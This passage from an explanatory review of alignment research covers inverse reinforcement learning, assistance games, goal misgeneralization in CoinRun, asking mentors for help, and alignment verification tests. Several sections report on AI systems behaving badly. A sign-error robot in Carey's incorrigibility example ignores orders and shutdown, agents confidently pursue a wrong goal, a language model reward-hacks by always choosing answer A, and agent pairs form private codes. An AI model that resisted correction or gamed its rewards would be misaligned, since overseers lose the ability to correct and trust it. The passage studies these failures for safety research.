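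An experimenter can't make a mouse jump from any place to any other, so Amin and Singh also tested a learner that could only add walls to a maze of 100 squares. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing, and a program gave the demonstrations. With the best single maze they tried, the learner's largest error in estimating a square's value was above 5. After 25 random mazes, it was 0.97. When the learner instead chose each maze to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible, the error fell to 0.27, and it took only 16 mazes to match the result of the 25 random ones. Most of the improvement came from using different mazes, and a smaller part came from choosing them well.

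*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* covers a more common situation, in which the learner has a fixed list of environments and a limited number of noisy demonstrations. The learner first asks for demonstrations in each environment in turn, until its estimate of the reward is reliable. It then picks the environment that should reveal most about the parts of the reward it knows least. From then on, the upper bound on its loss in the worst listed environment shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, however long the list is. If the learner just keeps cycling through the list, the guarantee gets weaker as the list grows. Some loss may remain in environments outside the list, because more demonstrations can't show parts of the reward that no listed environment can reveal.

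The paper tested this with a simulated teacher and 100 random mazes. A learner that skipped the warm-up needed 20 demonstrations to reach the loss that cycling reached with 100. The version with the warm-up, which is the one the guarantee covers, caught up only after about 60 demonstrations. In a separate test where all the environments revealed the same information, choosing among them did not help.

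The learner often chose mazes where walls blocked every goal. The noisy teacher then wandered at random, which showed that all the ordinary squares were worth the same.

### A partner that opens the doors

In these studies, an experimenter rebuilds the environment between demonstrations. A household robot can't do that, but its own behaviour is part of the situation a person faces. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' assistance game leaves the ambiguity unresolved because it takes place in a single environment, and suggests combining the game with several tasks. In *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (2022), Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis take a related approach in which the learner creates new environments by changing how it acts.

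The paper's main example is a game called Maze-Maker. The learner and the teacher move a cart around a grid of 49 cells to collect three rewards worth 1, 2 and 3 points, which disappear once collected. Only the teacher knows where the rewards are. All the doors between cells are locked, but at each step the learner can unlock two of the four doors around the cart, and the teacher then tries to move the cart through one. The paper calls the teacher "the human", but in the experiments it is a program.

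Each episode has four steps:

1. The learner commits to a policy, which states the doors it will open in each situation.
2. The teacher sees this policy and responds with the best policy of its own.
3. The learner observes the teacher's whole policy.
4. The learner discards every reward function under which that response would have been a mistake.

Game theorists call this order of play a Stackelberg game. The learner commits first by setting up the environment, and the teacher then acts in it. The teacher is literal, and its response is informative because the learner has changed the teacher's options.

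Step 4 uses Ng and Russell's condition for an optimal policy, with the learner's behaviour treated as part of the environment. If P is the table of transition probabilities when both policies are in play, and P_b is the same table when the teacher takes action b instead, a reward function r remains possible only if

(P − P_b)(I − γP)⁻¹ r ≥ 0 for every action b.

These inequalities are linear in r, so each episode simply adds more linear constraints. The learner then uses a randomly chosen objective to pick one of the remaining reward functions, works out the best joint plan for it and commits to its own half of that plan. It acts on this guess without pausing its help to experiment, and the teacher's response may show that the guess was wrong.

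### What one response can prove

A learner with enough control over the environment could identify the goal in one episode. Kleine Büning and colleagues prove that if the learner can give the teacher's actions any effects, then for some learner policy, the teacher's best response fits only the true reward function, up to a choice of units.

Their proof works like a set of lotteries. Suppose the learner guesses that three places are worth 0, 1 and 2. In each place, it offers the teacher an equal chance of going to any of the three, or an alternative:

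- In the place worth 0, the alternative is to go to the middle place for certain.
- In the middle place, it is a coin toss between the best and worst places.
- In the best place, it is a lottery that leaves out the best place.

Suppose the teacher takes the equal lottery every time. The first choice shows that the middle place is worth at most the average of the other two, and the second shows that it is worth at least that much, so its value must be exactly the average. The third shows that the place the learner thinks is best is at least as good as the one it thinks is worst. If the middle place were worth 1.5, the teacher would choose to go there for certain in the first case, and the learner would know that its guess was wrong.

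The learner needs the numbers 0, 1 and 2 to set up these lotteries, so the method can check a guess but can't produce one. The method also depends on how the teacher breaks ties, because a teacher with exactly these values is indifferent between the options in the first two places.

A learner with less control can get stuck. Suppose the maze has a reward of 1 on the left and a reward of 3 on the right, and the learner believes that only the left one exists. It opens only the doors on the left, and the teacher goes to the left reward, as the learner expected. The learner can't discover its mistake from the teacher's behaviour while it keeps the other doors locked.

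Kleine Büning and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that whenever a wrong reward function leads to a worse joint plan, at least one of the teacher's best responses looks like a mistake under that reward function. If this holds, and an error-free teacher breaks ties at random, the learner's average regret per episode falls to zero over time. In their experiments, picking at random among the remaining reward functions also helped the learner explore.

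### Interactive and passive learners compared

Kleine Büning and colleagues compared this learner with one that watched passively, in Maze-Maker and in randomly generated problems with 200 states. The passive learner saw the teacher respond to only one policy, chosen at random at the start. When the teacher made no errors, the interactive learner lost significantly less reward per episode than the passive one after only a few episodes.

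They also tested a noisy teacher with a β of 10, which the learner had to infer along with the reward. The learner saw a single run per episode instead of the whole policy, and each run had a 10 percent chance of ending at every step. The passive learner's estimates improved as it kept receiving new runs under the same initial policy, but the interactive learner's improved much more.

The passive learner saw only one environment, so these results show that variety helps. They don't show that the interactive learner chose its policies well, because the comparison doesn't include a learner that commits to a new random policy in each episode. In Amin and Singh's mazes, random variation alone accounted for most of the improvement.

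A noisy teacher also makes it harder for the learner to choose a policy to commit to. The learner can commit to its half of the best joint plan if the teacher makes no errors, but with a noisy teacher the best commitment may depend on where the episode starts. There may then be no single policy that is best from every state. Standard planning methods rely on such a policy, so Kleine Büning and colleagues offer approximations instead. The teacher must also know the learner's policy in advance. Kleine Büning and colleagues leave to future work the case in which the teacher sees only the learner's actions, as a person with a new robot usually would.

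### When the teacher wants something else

*Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) covers two sides that do not share a reward function, such as a car and a pedestrian at a crossing, or a network's defender and an attacker. The learner can observe its own reward but has to infer the other side's.

Their algorithm has two nested loops. In the inner loop, the learner plays its part of a joint policy and adjusts its estimate of the other side's reward to make the observed behaviour as probable as possible. In the outer loop, it uses that estimate to change its own part of the policy to increase its reward. Mao and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges at a rate of 1/√K, where K is the number of outer iterations.

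A teacher that shares the learner's reward has nothing to gain from misleading it, but when their rewards differ, the teacher's incentive to reveal its goal depends on what the learner will do with the information. A pedestrian wants a driver to know that they are about to cross, because the driver will then slow down, whereas an attacker wants to hide its target from a defender. Suppose the attacker wants data worth 10 points on server A, and the defender can protect only one server. The attacker could first probe server B, at a loss of 1 point. If the defender concludes that B is the target and protects it, the attacker ends up with 9 points. It would have got nothing by revealing its target. A defender that expects this trick will learn little from any probe.

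Mao and colleagues' model leaves out such deception. The other side acts on its true reward function, and the learner treats those actions as sincere. This assumption is more realistic for the pedestrian than for the attacker, who could exploit a defender that learns this way.

### Goals and irrationality

All these methods assume that the learner knows how the teacher turns its goal into actions, except perhaps the value of β. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what a learner can infer from behaviour without that assumption. They model a person as a reward function and a "planner", a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The learner sees only the resulting policy.

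Suppose someone always opens the box with chocolate in it. At least three explanations fit:

| How the person chooses | What the person wants |
|---|---|
| Takes the best option | Chocolate |
| Takes the worst option | To avoid chocolate |
| Takes the chocolate, whatever the reward | Nothing in particular |

All three explanations predict that the person will follow the chocolate, so swapping the boxes or moving them to another building doesn't help tell the explanations apart. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. Whatever the learner then does, its regret is at least half the maximum possible under some reward function that fits the behaviour.

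Preferring simple explanations, as scientists usually do when several fit, doesn't rule out the implausible ones here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and the reward function. Any pair that fits reproduces the person's behaviour, so its description can't be much shorter than a description of the behaviour alone. A planner that produces this behaviour whatever the reward adds almost nothing to that length, so it is among the simplest explanations. Turning a sensible explanation into its opposite, as in the second row of the table, also takes very little extra code.

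The explanation that most people would accept is probably longer, because it has to specify the person's biases and how strong each one is. For example, irrelevant numbers such as the last digits of a social security number can affect how much people will pay for something, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann support the conjecture that this explanation is longer with examples, but they don't prove it. The argument also depends on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest.

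Armstrong and Mindermann give the main reply to their proof in their conclusion. People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and these judgments often agree, even though the proof applies to people too. People must therefore share assumptions that they did not get from observation, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. A learner that starts with a few of these might infer the rest from data. The noisy-expert model is one such assumption, but it is too strong, because people also make systematic errors. Armstrong and Mindermann see promise in a method that starts from this assumption and then adapts its model of the planner to fit those errors.

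Asking the person still requires such assumptions, because an answer is also behaviour and the learner has to assume that it reflects what the person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people's judgements of their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

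## CoinRun and the learner that is confident in the wrong goal

A learner that tracks several possible goals can detect when it is unsure which one is intended, and ask. An agent trained by reinforcement learning usually doesn't track possible goals. It learns from rewards instead of demonstrations, and the resulting policy acts as if it had a goal. If two goals earn the same rewards throughout training, the agent may pursue either one afterwards without any sign of uncertainty.

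The standard example is CoinRun, a simple video game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to measure how well agents cope with new levels. The agent starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right. Hitting an obstacle ends the level, and the agent earns a reward only for reaching the coin.

### Running past the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall, and the agents learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward on every training level, so nothing in training favoured the first over the second.

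Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization. The agent keeps its skills in a new environment but pursues a different goal from the one its training rewarded. They compare it to the ambiguity in Amin and Singh's maze, where the agent's goal becomes clear only when someone moves the walls.

"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" gives a formal definition that treats the agent's own behaviour as a demonstration. An observer calculates how probable the behaviour is for an agent with a goal, averaged over many possible goals, and how probable it is for a policy with no goal. The agent counts as having misgeneralized its goal if the first probability is higher but the agent earns little reward. In a small grid, this method gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent heading for the goal's old position was pursuing a goal, and 0.07 for an agent that got stuck when it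 started from a new place.

To find out what the CoinRun agent was pursuing, the researchers let it pass through the wall at the end of the level. All 114 times it got there, it kept going right, so its behaviour fits "move right" better than "reach the wall". But the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest estimates next to the wall. In 950 images, the coin made no discernible difference to those estimates.

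An agent that ignores the coin still bumps into it fairly often. In *CoinRun* (2023), a replication, the trained agent got the randomly placed coin in 59.13 percent of levels, compared with 55.50 percent for a baseline agent. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. Someone who looked only at the score could easily conclude that the agent was trying to get the coin and sometimes failed.

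### How much variety prevents it

In Langosco and colleagues' experiments, placing the coin at random in 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. In another replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) spread the coins over the rightmost 20 percent of the level, and the agent then found coins anywhere.

Later results are less reassuring. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was usually in the top left corner of a maze. With standard training, the mouse kept heading for the corner unless about 10 percent of the training mazes had the cheese elsewhere. The share required was similar in a game with keys and chests, but 1 percent was enough in a third environment.

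If 2 mazes in 100 have the cheese somewhere other than the corner, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 2 percent of the reward it could earn. Training rarely produces a perfect policy, so the mouse may still be going to the corner every time when training ends.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest training the agent against an adversary, a program that picks the levels where the agent's regret is highest. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret wherever the cheese is away from the corner, so the adversary picks more of those mazes. They prove that a policy can't misgeneralize on any level the adversary could have picked if it nearly minimizes its worst-case regret. In the maze experiment, every version of the method worked when 1 percent of mazes had the cheese away from the corner, but some failed when such mazes were rarer. In the game with keys and chests, one version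 did worse than standard training because it estimated regret badly. The method also needs a correct reward signal in the rare levels.

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained agents in over 100 ways and tested each in more than 250 unfamiliar environments to see whether training predicts which goal an agent will pursue. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) produced the effect seen in CoinRun in a language model. In part of the model's training, the correct answer to every multiple-choice question was A, and the model learned to choose A regardless of which answer was right.

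### Permission to ask a mentor

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested a CoinRun agent that could ask for help when it met something unfamiliar. The test used 1,000 levels with randomly placed coins. Each time the agent asked, a mentor program trained on such levels chose the agent's next action.

The researchers set no budget and no penalty for asking. Instead, they compared methods that asked on the same share of steps. They tried two kinds of trigger:

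- **Doubt about the next action.** The agent asks when, for example, the probability of its most likely action falls below a threshold. There were five such measures. The thresholds came from the training levels, so a threshold at the 20th percentile made the agent ask on about 20 percent of steps.
- **An unusual view.** A separate program, trained on ordinary levels, scores how unusual the current view is. One version used the raw image and the other used the agent's internal representation of it.

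The agent collected more coins with each of these methods than it did alone. But asking at random worked significantly better than asking when the agent was unsure of its next action, however that doubt was measured, and about as well as asking when a detector flagged an unusual view.

The timing of the requests helps explain this. An agent that asked for help when it was unsure of its next action asked mostly at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin. It rarely asked when it came across the coin in the middle of a level, even though the coin's position was the only thing that had changed. The detector that used the agent's internal representation triggered requests throughout the level, but they were unrelated to the coin. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests worked because many came early, when the mentor could still guide the agent to the coin.

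To see how much better an agent could do, the researchers trained two more programs on the test levels to decide when to ask. A real agent couldn't be trained this way because it wouldn't have the new environment in advance. The program that saw the image asked on 11.4 percent of steps when a coin was present and never when it was absent. The one that saw only the agent's internal representation asked on 6.1 percent of steps with a coin and 13.4 percent without. It had learned to ask near ledges, where coins often lay. Both did better than the mentor playing alone. The second program's behaviour suggests that the agent's internal representation doesn't include the coin, in which case no trigger based on that representation can react to it.

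Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, extended the comparison to 23 methods and 19 environments, including grid puzzles, video games and simulated robot arms. Their benchmark, YRC-Bench, penalizes asking for help instead of capping it. Each step under the expert's control reduces the agent's reward by a fraction of the average reward per step, and a method's score combines its results at several penalty levels. At the highest penalty, an agent that hands over the whole task earns almost no reward. The experts are programs, and the agent never interacts with them during training.

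No method came first in more than 3 of the 19 environments, and asking at random again did surprisingly well. In 10 environments, a program trained on the test conditions did substantially better than the best method a real agent could use, so there were better moments to ask than these methods found. Simple measures of doubt came close to the best possible result in a few cases, such as a larger grid with a key and a locked door. There the agent had learned the right goal but lacked practice.

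The benchmark includes CoinRun but makes the levels harder instead of moving the coin, so it tests whether an agent asks when it lacks a skill, not when it has the wrong goal. Danesh and colleagues don't report whether requests generally came before or after mistakes.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) makes a theoretical case for asking. It describes an agent that asks a mentor for help in unfamiliar states and, under standard assumptions, performs nearly as well as the mentor while asking less and less often. The agent needs a measure of how similar two states are to recognize unfamiliar ones. In CoinRun, that measure would have to rate two states as very different even if they differed only by the few pixels that change when the coin moves.

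### When the true goal is not on the list

A learner with an explicit belief about the goal can have the same problem, because its uncertainty covers only the goals it considers. Suppose a teacher wants the coin, but the learner considers only three goals: reaching the right end, reaching the top, and returning to the start. At each junction, the teacher can go right, up or left. The learner expects the teacher to take the direction that fits the teacher's goal 80 percent of the time and each of the other two 10 percent of the time.

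The coins lie in various places, and over ten junctions the teacher goes right five times, up three times and left twice. If the goal were "right end", the probability of these moves would be 0.8⁵ × 0.1⁵, or about 3,277 in a billion. The table also shows the learner's belief after ten more junctions with the same mix of moves.

| Candidate goal | Probability of the first ten moves | Belief after 10 | Belief after 20 |
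|---|---|---|---|
| Right end | 3,277 in a billion | 98.3% | 99.98% |
| Top | 51 in a billion | 1.5% | 0.02% |
| Start | 6 in a billion | 0.2% | Below 0.001% |

None of the three candidate goals is correct, yet the learner's uncertainty falls from 1.58 bits to 0.13 after ten junctions and 0.003 after twenty. With the payoffs from the two boxes, it would value a perfect answer at only 0.35 points after ten junctions, so it wouldn't ask if asking carried a penalty of 1 point. If it did ask which goal was right, the teacher would have no correct option to choose.

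Bayes' rule compares the candidate goals only with one another, so rescaling their probabilities to sum to 1 hides how badly they all fit. The learner could check the fit separately. A teacher heading for the right end should go right about 16 times in 20, and the chance of going right 10 times or fewer is about 0.3 percent.

But this check works only because the coins were in various places. If they had always been at the right end, the teacher would have gone right every time, and the goal "right end" would have fitted the demonstrations perfectly. The CoinRun agent was trained on levels like that. It had no list of goals to compare, but its doubt about its next action may not reveal the problem either, because an agent can be sure how to run right even when it shouldn't.

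### A sign error that no order can correct

*The Off-Switch Game* traces a robot's incentive to accept correction to its uncertainty about the goal. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a programming error can remove that incentive in an assistance game.

In Carey's first example, the person knows a number θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the robot doesn't. A safe action earns 1 point, and a risky one earns 2 − 52θ, which is either 2 or −50. The person tells the robot which action to take, and the robot treats the order as evidence about θ. One robot in ten has a sign error and calculates the risky reward as 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54.

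The faulty robot prefers the risky action whatever θ is, so no order can change its choice. In 5 percent of cases the robot is faulty and θ is 1, and the pair loses 50 points. Even if everything else goes as well as possible, the average is

0.5 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 − 0.05 × 50 = −1.05.

Giving the person a shutdown command worth 0 points doesn't help, because the faulty robot expects at least 2 points from carrying on. The robot starts with a correct belief about θ, including the right amount of uncertainty, but under its faulty formula θ makes no difference to what it should do.

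If the designers force the robot to obey the shutdown command, the person can get a positive average score. The person earns 0.9 points by ordering the safe action first, then ordering a shutdown if the robot ignores that order. Forcing the robot to obey fails if it can avoid the states where the command works. The designers could reward the robot for shutting down, but if the reward is large, a correctly programmed robot shuts down too, and the person gains nothing. They could instead give it exactly the reward it would have received by continuing, but then the robot would avoid the command for any small benefit.

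Carey adds that a wrong prior, the robot's starting belief, can cause the same problem. Suppose the robot has the right formula, and people give the wrong order once in 200 times. An order to play safe then multiplies the odds that θ is 1 by 199. The robot should obey if the probability that θ is 1 is then above 1/52. If that probability started below about 1 in 10,000, the order doesn't raise it enough, so the robot treats the order as a mistake and takes the risky action.

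### Adding doubt on purpose

Carey considers the natural reply that the robot should be uncertain about everything that could matter. This works in the first example. If the faulty robot allows a 10 percent chance that its formula has the wrong sign, then before the order it assigns a 5 percent probability to the risky action losing 50 points. An order to play safe raises that probability to 91 percent, and the robot obeys.

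The learner at the junctions can do something similar by adding a fourth candidate, "something else", which predicts each direction a third of the time. If it starts with equal belief in all four, then after the first ten moves it gives 84 percent to "something else" and 16 percent to "right end", which is a good reason to ask an open question. But if the teacher had gone right all ten times, the learner would give "right end" more than 99.9 percent. Broadening the prior therefore makes the learner less certain when every specific candidate fits the evidence badly, but it doesn't help when a wrong candidate fits well.

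Carey answers that nobody can compute a belief over all possible worlds and values, so designers have to rely on shortcuts, which can contain errors too. In one proposal, the robot obeys every order for a trial period while it checks how well it predicts them, and it keeps obeying after that if its predictions are poor. Carey imagines a robot that can't distinguish a good action from a bad one and records both as the same action. It predicts the person's orders perfectly, passes the check, and then performs the bad action every time. An agent that doesn't represent the coin may have a similar problem.

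*Human Control* (2023) proves that an agent in an assistance game responds properly to shutdown requests under certain conditions. For example, the person must never request an unnecessary shutdown, and the agent must know what the person has observed. Carey would rather have shutdown depend on a small module that engineers can verify separately and that works even if the rest of the system has large errors.

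### A driving test for goals

Someone who knows the goal can also test the robot. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) compare this to a driving test in *Value Alignment Verification*. The tester only needs to find out whether the robot's goal leads to the right behaviour, not what the goal is. A robot is exactly aligned if its policy is optimal under the tester's reward function.

The method uses the same kind of inequalities as machine teaching, and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features:

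1. Find the best actions in every state under the tester's reward function.
2. For each best action a and each worse action b, write down the condition wᵀ(μ_a − μ_b) > 0. Here w is the robot's list of weights, and the feature counts μ assume that the tester's best policy follows.
3. Remove every condition that follows from the others.
4. Ask questions whose answers establish the remaining conditions, such as which of two paths the robot prefers.

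The inequality has to be strict to exclude a robot that assigns zero value to everything and so rates all policies equally. The test depends only on the tester's goal, so the tester can prepare it once and use it for every robot.

In one example, a robot has to cross an island. The green exit is worth 50 points, each white square −1 and each water square −50. Two questions are enough to check the robot's preferences, one on whether it would rather reach the exit than visit more white squares, and the other on whether it would rather cross white squares than water.

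This test covers one environment. If the tester can build environments freely, two are enough to check a robot for all environments with the same states and rewards. As in Amin and Singh's method, the robot chooses in each state between staying there and taking a gamble that leads to either the best or the worst state. Their learner needed more environments because it had to narrow down each value step by step, but the tester already knows the values and only has to check them.

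Suppose a state is worth 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the first environment, the gamble leads to the best state with probability 0.59, so a robot with the right goal should stay. In the second, the probability is 0.61, so it should gamble. A robot that stays in every intermediate state of the first environment and gambles in every one of the second values each state within 0.01 of the tester's value. With a discount factor of 0.9, it can then lose at most 0.2 points out of a possible 10, whatever actions the new environment offers. (The proof leaves out a robot that values all states equally, which could pass by breaking ties the right way.)

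The number of environments stays at two however many states there are, but the number of answers grows because the tester needs the robot's whole policy in each environment. For 100 states, that means 98 choices per environment.

The guarantees assume that the robot acts optimally for some reward function, so that the tester can use the robot's answers to predict its behaviour elsewhere. They also assume that the robot's answers match its behaviour. The test for a single environment requires the robot and the tester to share features.

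If the tester can only watch a robot's actions and can't assume that it is rational, no finite test can make the tester certain that the robot is aligned. A robot that picks among four actions at random would pass a ten-question test with one right answer per question about once in a million attempts. Brown and colleagues therefore tried rules of thumb for choosing which states to test. A test based on the machine-teaching algorithm SCOT caught nearly all of the misaligned agents in their simulations.

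A tester needs to know much less to fail an agent than to pass it. If the tester puts the coin in the middle of a CoinRun level and the agent runs past it, the agent has made a mistake under the tester's reward function. The tester can conclude this without knowing anything about the agent's features or how sure it was.

A tester has to know the goal to write the test, but most people can't write down their reward function. Brown and colleagues therefore also built tests from a person's choices between pairs of driving paths. With a simulated person, the best tests classified every robot correctly, and one of these needed only 6 of the 100 original questions. In a small pilot with real human choices, the test was 72 percent accurate. Such a test can also miss the same thing the learner missed. In CoinRun, for example, if the features that describe the paths leave out the coin, none of the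 questions will be about it.

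## Agents that develop their own way of asking and answering

In the active-learning studies, the designers decided what counted as a question, whether that was picking a starting square, naming a feature or calling a mentor. In *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019) trained two agents together on tasks where only one knew the goal, with no built-in way to ask questions and no channel for messages. In one experiment, the learner still began to ask questions.

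### Two agents and ten objects

Two agents move around a grid of 25 squares with ten objects of two kinds. Only one agent, the teacher, knows which kind is right. When either agent enters a square with an object, the object disappears, and both agents gain 1 point if it is the right kind or lose 1 if it is not. An episode lasts ten steps, and at each step both agents can move one square or stay where they are.

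Each agent is a neural network that has a memory and learns to estimate how much reward each move will lead to. The memory starts empty in every episode, so the learner can't remember which kind counted last time. The learner also gets no reward until the episode ends, which leaves the teacher's behaviour as its only evidence about the goal. But the networks persist across episodes, and they adjust to each other over 15 million episodes of practice.

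Woodward and colleagues repeated the training ten times and tested each pair on 100 new tasks. In a second version, the pair lost 0.4 points each time the teacher moved.

| Pair | Joint score, free movement | Learner's share | Joint score, movement penalty | Learner's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner knows the goal | 4.9 | 2.4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Learner has to infer it | 4.6 | 1.3 | 3.6 | 3.2 |
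| Learner has no memory | 4.1 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Teacher alone | 4.0 | – | 1.2 | – |

The learner achieved about two thirds of the improvement that knowing the goal would have brought when movement was free, and 86 percent when movement was penalized. A teacher that could move freely collected objects for its own sake, and the learner got demonstrations as a by-product. A penalized teacher moved little and left most of the collecting to the learner. In one recorded episode, the learner worked out the goal from the teacher's lack of movement, much as the cook's pause revealed the recipe in the sandwich game.

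### A step into view and a step in reply

In another experiment, each agent could see only the squares next to it. The learner stayed close to the teacher until one of the teacher's moves revealed the goal, then collected objects by itself. Staying close is a way of seeking information that doesn't require the teacher to respond.

Woodward and colleagues tested whether questions would emerge by putting the agents in a small L-shaped space with a single object. In half the episodes, the learner could see for itself whether the object counted. The teacher couldn't tell which episodes these were, and it lost 0.1 points for each move, so volunteering the answer would often have wasted points.

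After training, a learner that didn't know whether the object counted moved into the teacher's view. The teacher then moved until it could see the object. If the object counted, the teacher took one more step towards it; otherwise, the teacher stayed still. The learner collected the object or left it alone accordingly.

A calculation shows why this helps. Suppose the object counts half the time, and an answer takes one move to see the object plus a second move if it counts. Answering then loses 0.15 points on average. The learner averages 0.5 points with an answer and zero with a guess. The pair would therefore average 0.35 points if the teacher answered in every episode, and about 0.43 if it answered only when the learner asked. The trained pairs scored 0.4.

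The learner's approach counts as a question only at the right moment. In one episode, a learner that already knew the object was bad later wandered into view, and the teacher didn't react. The experiment also had only eight possible tasks, and the agents had practised all of them. It shows that asking can emerge from a shared reward, but it doesn't show that these agents could ask about anything new.

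### Ten people and a private code

Woodward and colleagues then replaced the teacher with people. The objects were lemons and plums, and the learner saw the grid as an image. Ten participants each played 20 games with one of the trained learners and 20 games alone. They were told that the learner had to find out from them which fruit was correct.

People averaged 3.8 points alone and 4.2 with a learner, a significant improvement, while learners averaged 4.6 with the teacher programs they had trained with. Scores with people were lower because the learner sometimes inferred the wrong goal, and in 12 percent of episodes it collected the wrong fruit throughout. Without those episodes the average was 4.7, as good as with a program. From these averages, the pair's score when the learner was wrong works out to only about half a point, far less than a person scored alone. The learner could not notice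 its mistake because it saw no rewards during the game.

Woodward and colleagues blame co-adaptation, meaning that each learner had become used to one teacher's habits. They saw such habits in the experiment with restricted views, where both agents tended to make their first move in the same direction, but that direction differed between training runs. If an agent that starts left is paired with one that starts right, they are two squares apart after one step and can no longer see each other.

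Pairs of agents can differ in their code for the goal in the same way, as with the opposite codes in the office-supplies game. A first step to the left might mean lemons in one pair and plums in another. Both pairs do equally well, so which code a pair learns depends on chance in training. If the pairs swap learners, both learners collect the wrong fruit every time.

### Agreeing on a code while playing

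Two agents with different habits could still settle on a code if they kept working together. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues analyse how quickly they can do this in a repeated version of the assistance game. In each of T rounds, the teacher sees the current goal and acts, and the learner sees only that action and responds. Both then receive a reward between 0 and 1 that depends on the goal and the two actions. The goal can change every round.

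Their measure of success, assistance regret, compares the pair with the best fixed code. Here a code consists of a teacher policy, which assigns an action to each goal, and a learner policy, which assigns a response to each teacher action. The formula is

assistance regret = α × (total reward of the best fixed code) − (total reward the pair earned),

where hindsight determines the best code and α is a fraction that sets the standard. (Regret in the earlier sections was the loss from acting on a wrong goal. This version also includes the loss from failing to understand each other.) If the best code would have earned 900 points over 1,000 rounds, a pair that earned 500 has a regret of 400 at α = 1 but only 69 at α = 0.632.

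The teacher and the learner should learn in different ways. The teacher has seen every past goal, so it can work out what a single planner in charge of both agents would do, and then play the teacher's half of that plan. The learner doesn't know its own half, so it tries out responses to each teacher action and favours those that have earned the most reward. This works only while the teacher's actions keep their meaning, and each change to the teacher's policy makes some of what the learner has found out useless. The teacher should therefore change policy rarely, and the learner should adapt quickly when it does.

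The total regret is at most the planner's own regret plus what the learner loses by having to keep up. If we ignore constants, logarithms and the numbers of actions, the planner needs about √T changes of policy, and a learner that faces p changes loses about √(Tp). With p = √T, this comes to

√(T × √T) = T^(3/4).

Over 10,000 rounds, T^(3/4) is 1,000, or 0.1 points per round, and the loss per round keeps shrinking as play continues. But the bound also grows with the number of actions, so the guarantee is weaker than these figures suggest. With five actions on each side, the main term is 25 times larger, even without the logarithm and the hidden constant. With α at 0.632, the bound then guarantees nothing until the agents have played about 2.4 million rounds, although they might learn faster in practice.

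The rate improves to T^(1/2) if the agents agree beforehand on a random string of teacher actions that means "new policy" and a table that gives every possible learner policy its own sequence of teacher actions. When the plan changes, the teacher plays the string and then the sequence for the new policy, so the learner doesn't have to find that policy by trial and error. If each agent has five actions and they play 10,000 rounds, the string takes 12 rounds and the sequence takes 5. The agents may earn nothing in those 17 rounds. The chance that the string ever appears by accident is at most 1 in 10,000.

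No method can improve on T^(1/2) by more than logarithmic factors. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave open whether two agents can reach this rate without the prior agreement.

### Where the 63 percent comes from

Both rates apply to α = 1 − 1/e (about 0.63), the limit for efficient algorithms mentioned earlier. This limit exists because a good code is hard to compute. A teacher with k possible actions can send at most k different signals, so the learner can use at most k different responses. If there are more goals than signals, the planner has to pick the k responses that together suit as many goals as possible, which is called the maximum coverage problem.

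A simple method picks the response that suits the most goals, then the one that suits the most of the remaining goals, and so on. Suppose some set of k responses would suit every goal. Then at each step, at least one of them suits 1/k or more of the goals that are left. After k steps, the fraction still left is at most

(1 − 1/k)^k.

This is 0.25 for two signals and 0.35 for ten, and it approaches 1/e, or about 0.37, as the number of signals grows. The method therefore always covers at least 63 percent of the goals. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues instead solve a smoothed version of the problem and round the result at random, which guarantees the same fraction.

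Feige proved in 1998 that guaranteeing a larger fraction is NP-hard. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues extend this result to learning by turning any coverage problem into an assistance game in which the teacher's actions serve only as signals. If an efficient pair of learners could beat 63 percent in every such game, a computer could run them and check whether any code they used covered enough goals. It might miss a good code by chance, but it would never report one that didn't exist. RP is the class of problems that fast randomized algorithms can solve with this one-sided error, so such learners would imply RP = NP.

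The result concerns the hardest large games. With five actions on each side, the learner has only 3,125 possible policies, so a computer can check them all.

### What this learner gets to see

The theory assumes that the learner sees the reward after each round. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' original game, only the teacher sees it, and Woodward and colleagues' learner sees no reward until the episode ends. A learner that sees its rewards doesn't have to work out what the teacher's behaviour means, because it can treat each of the teacher's actions as an arbitrary label and find the right response by trial and error. A household robot could do this only if its owner rated every attempt, and the owner would also have to carry out the planner's calculations.

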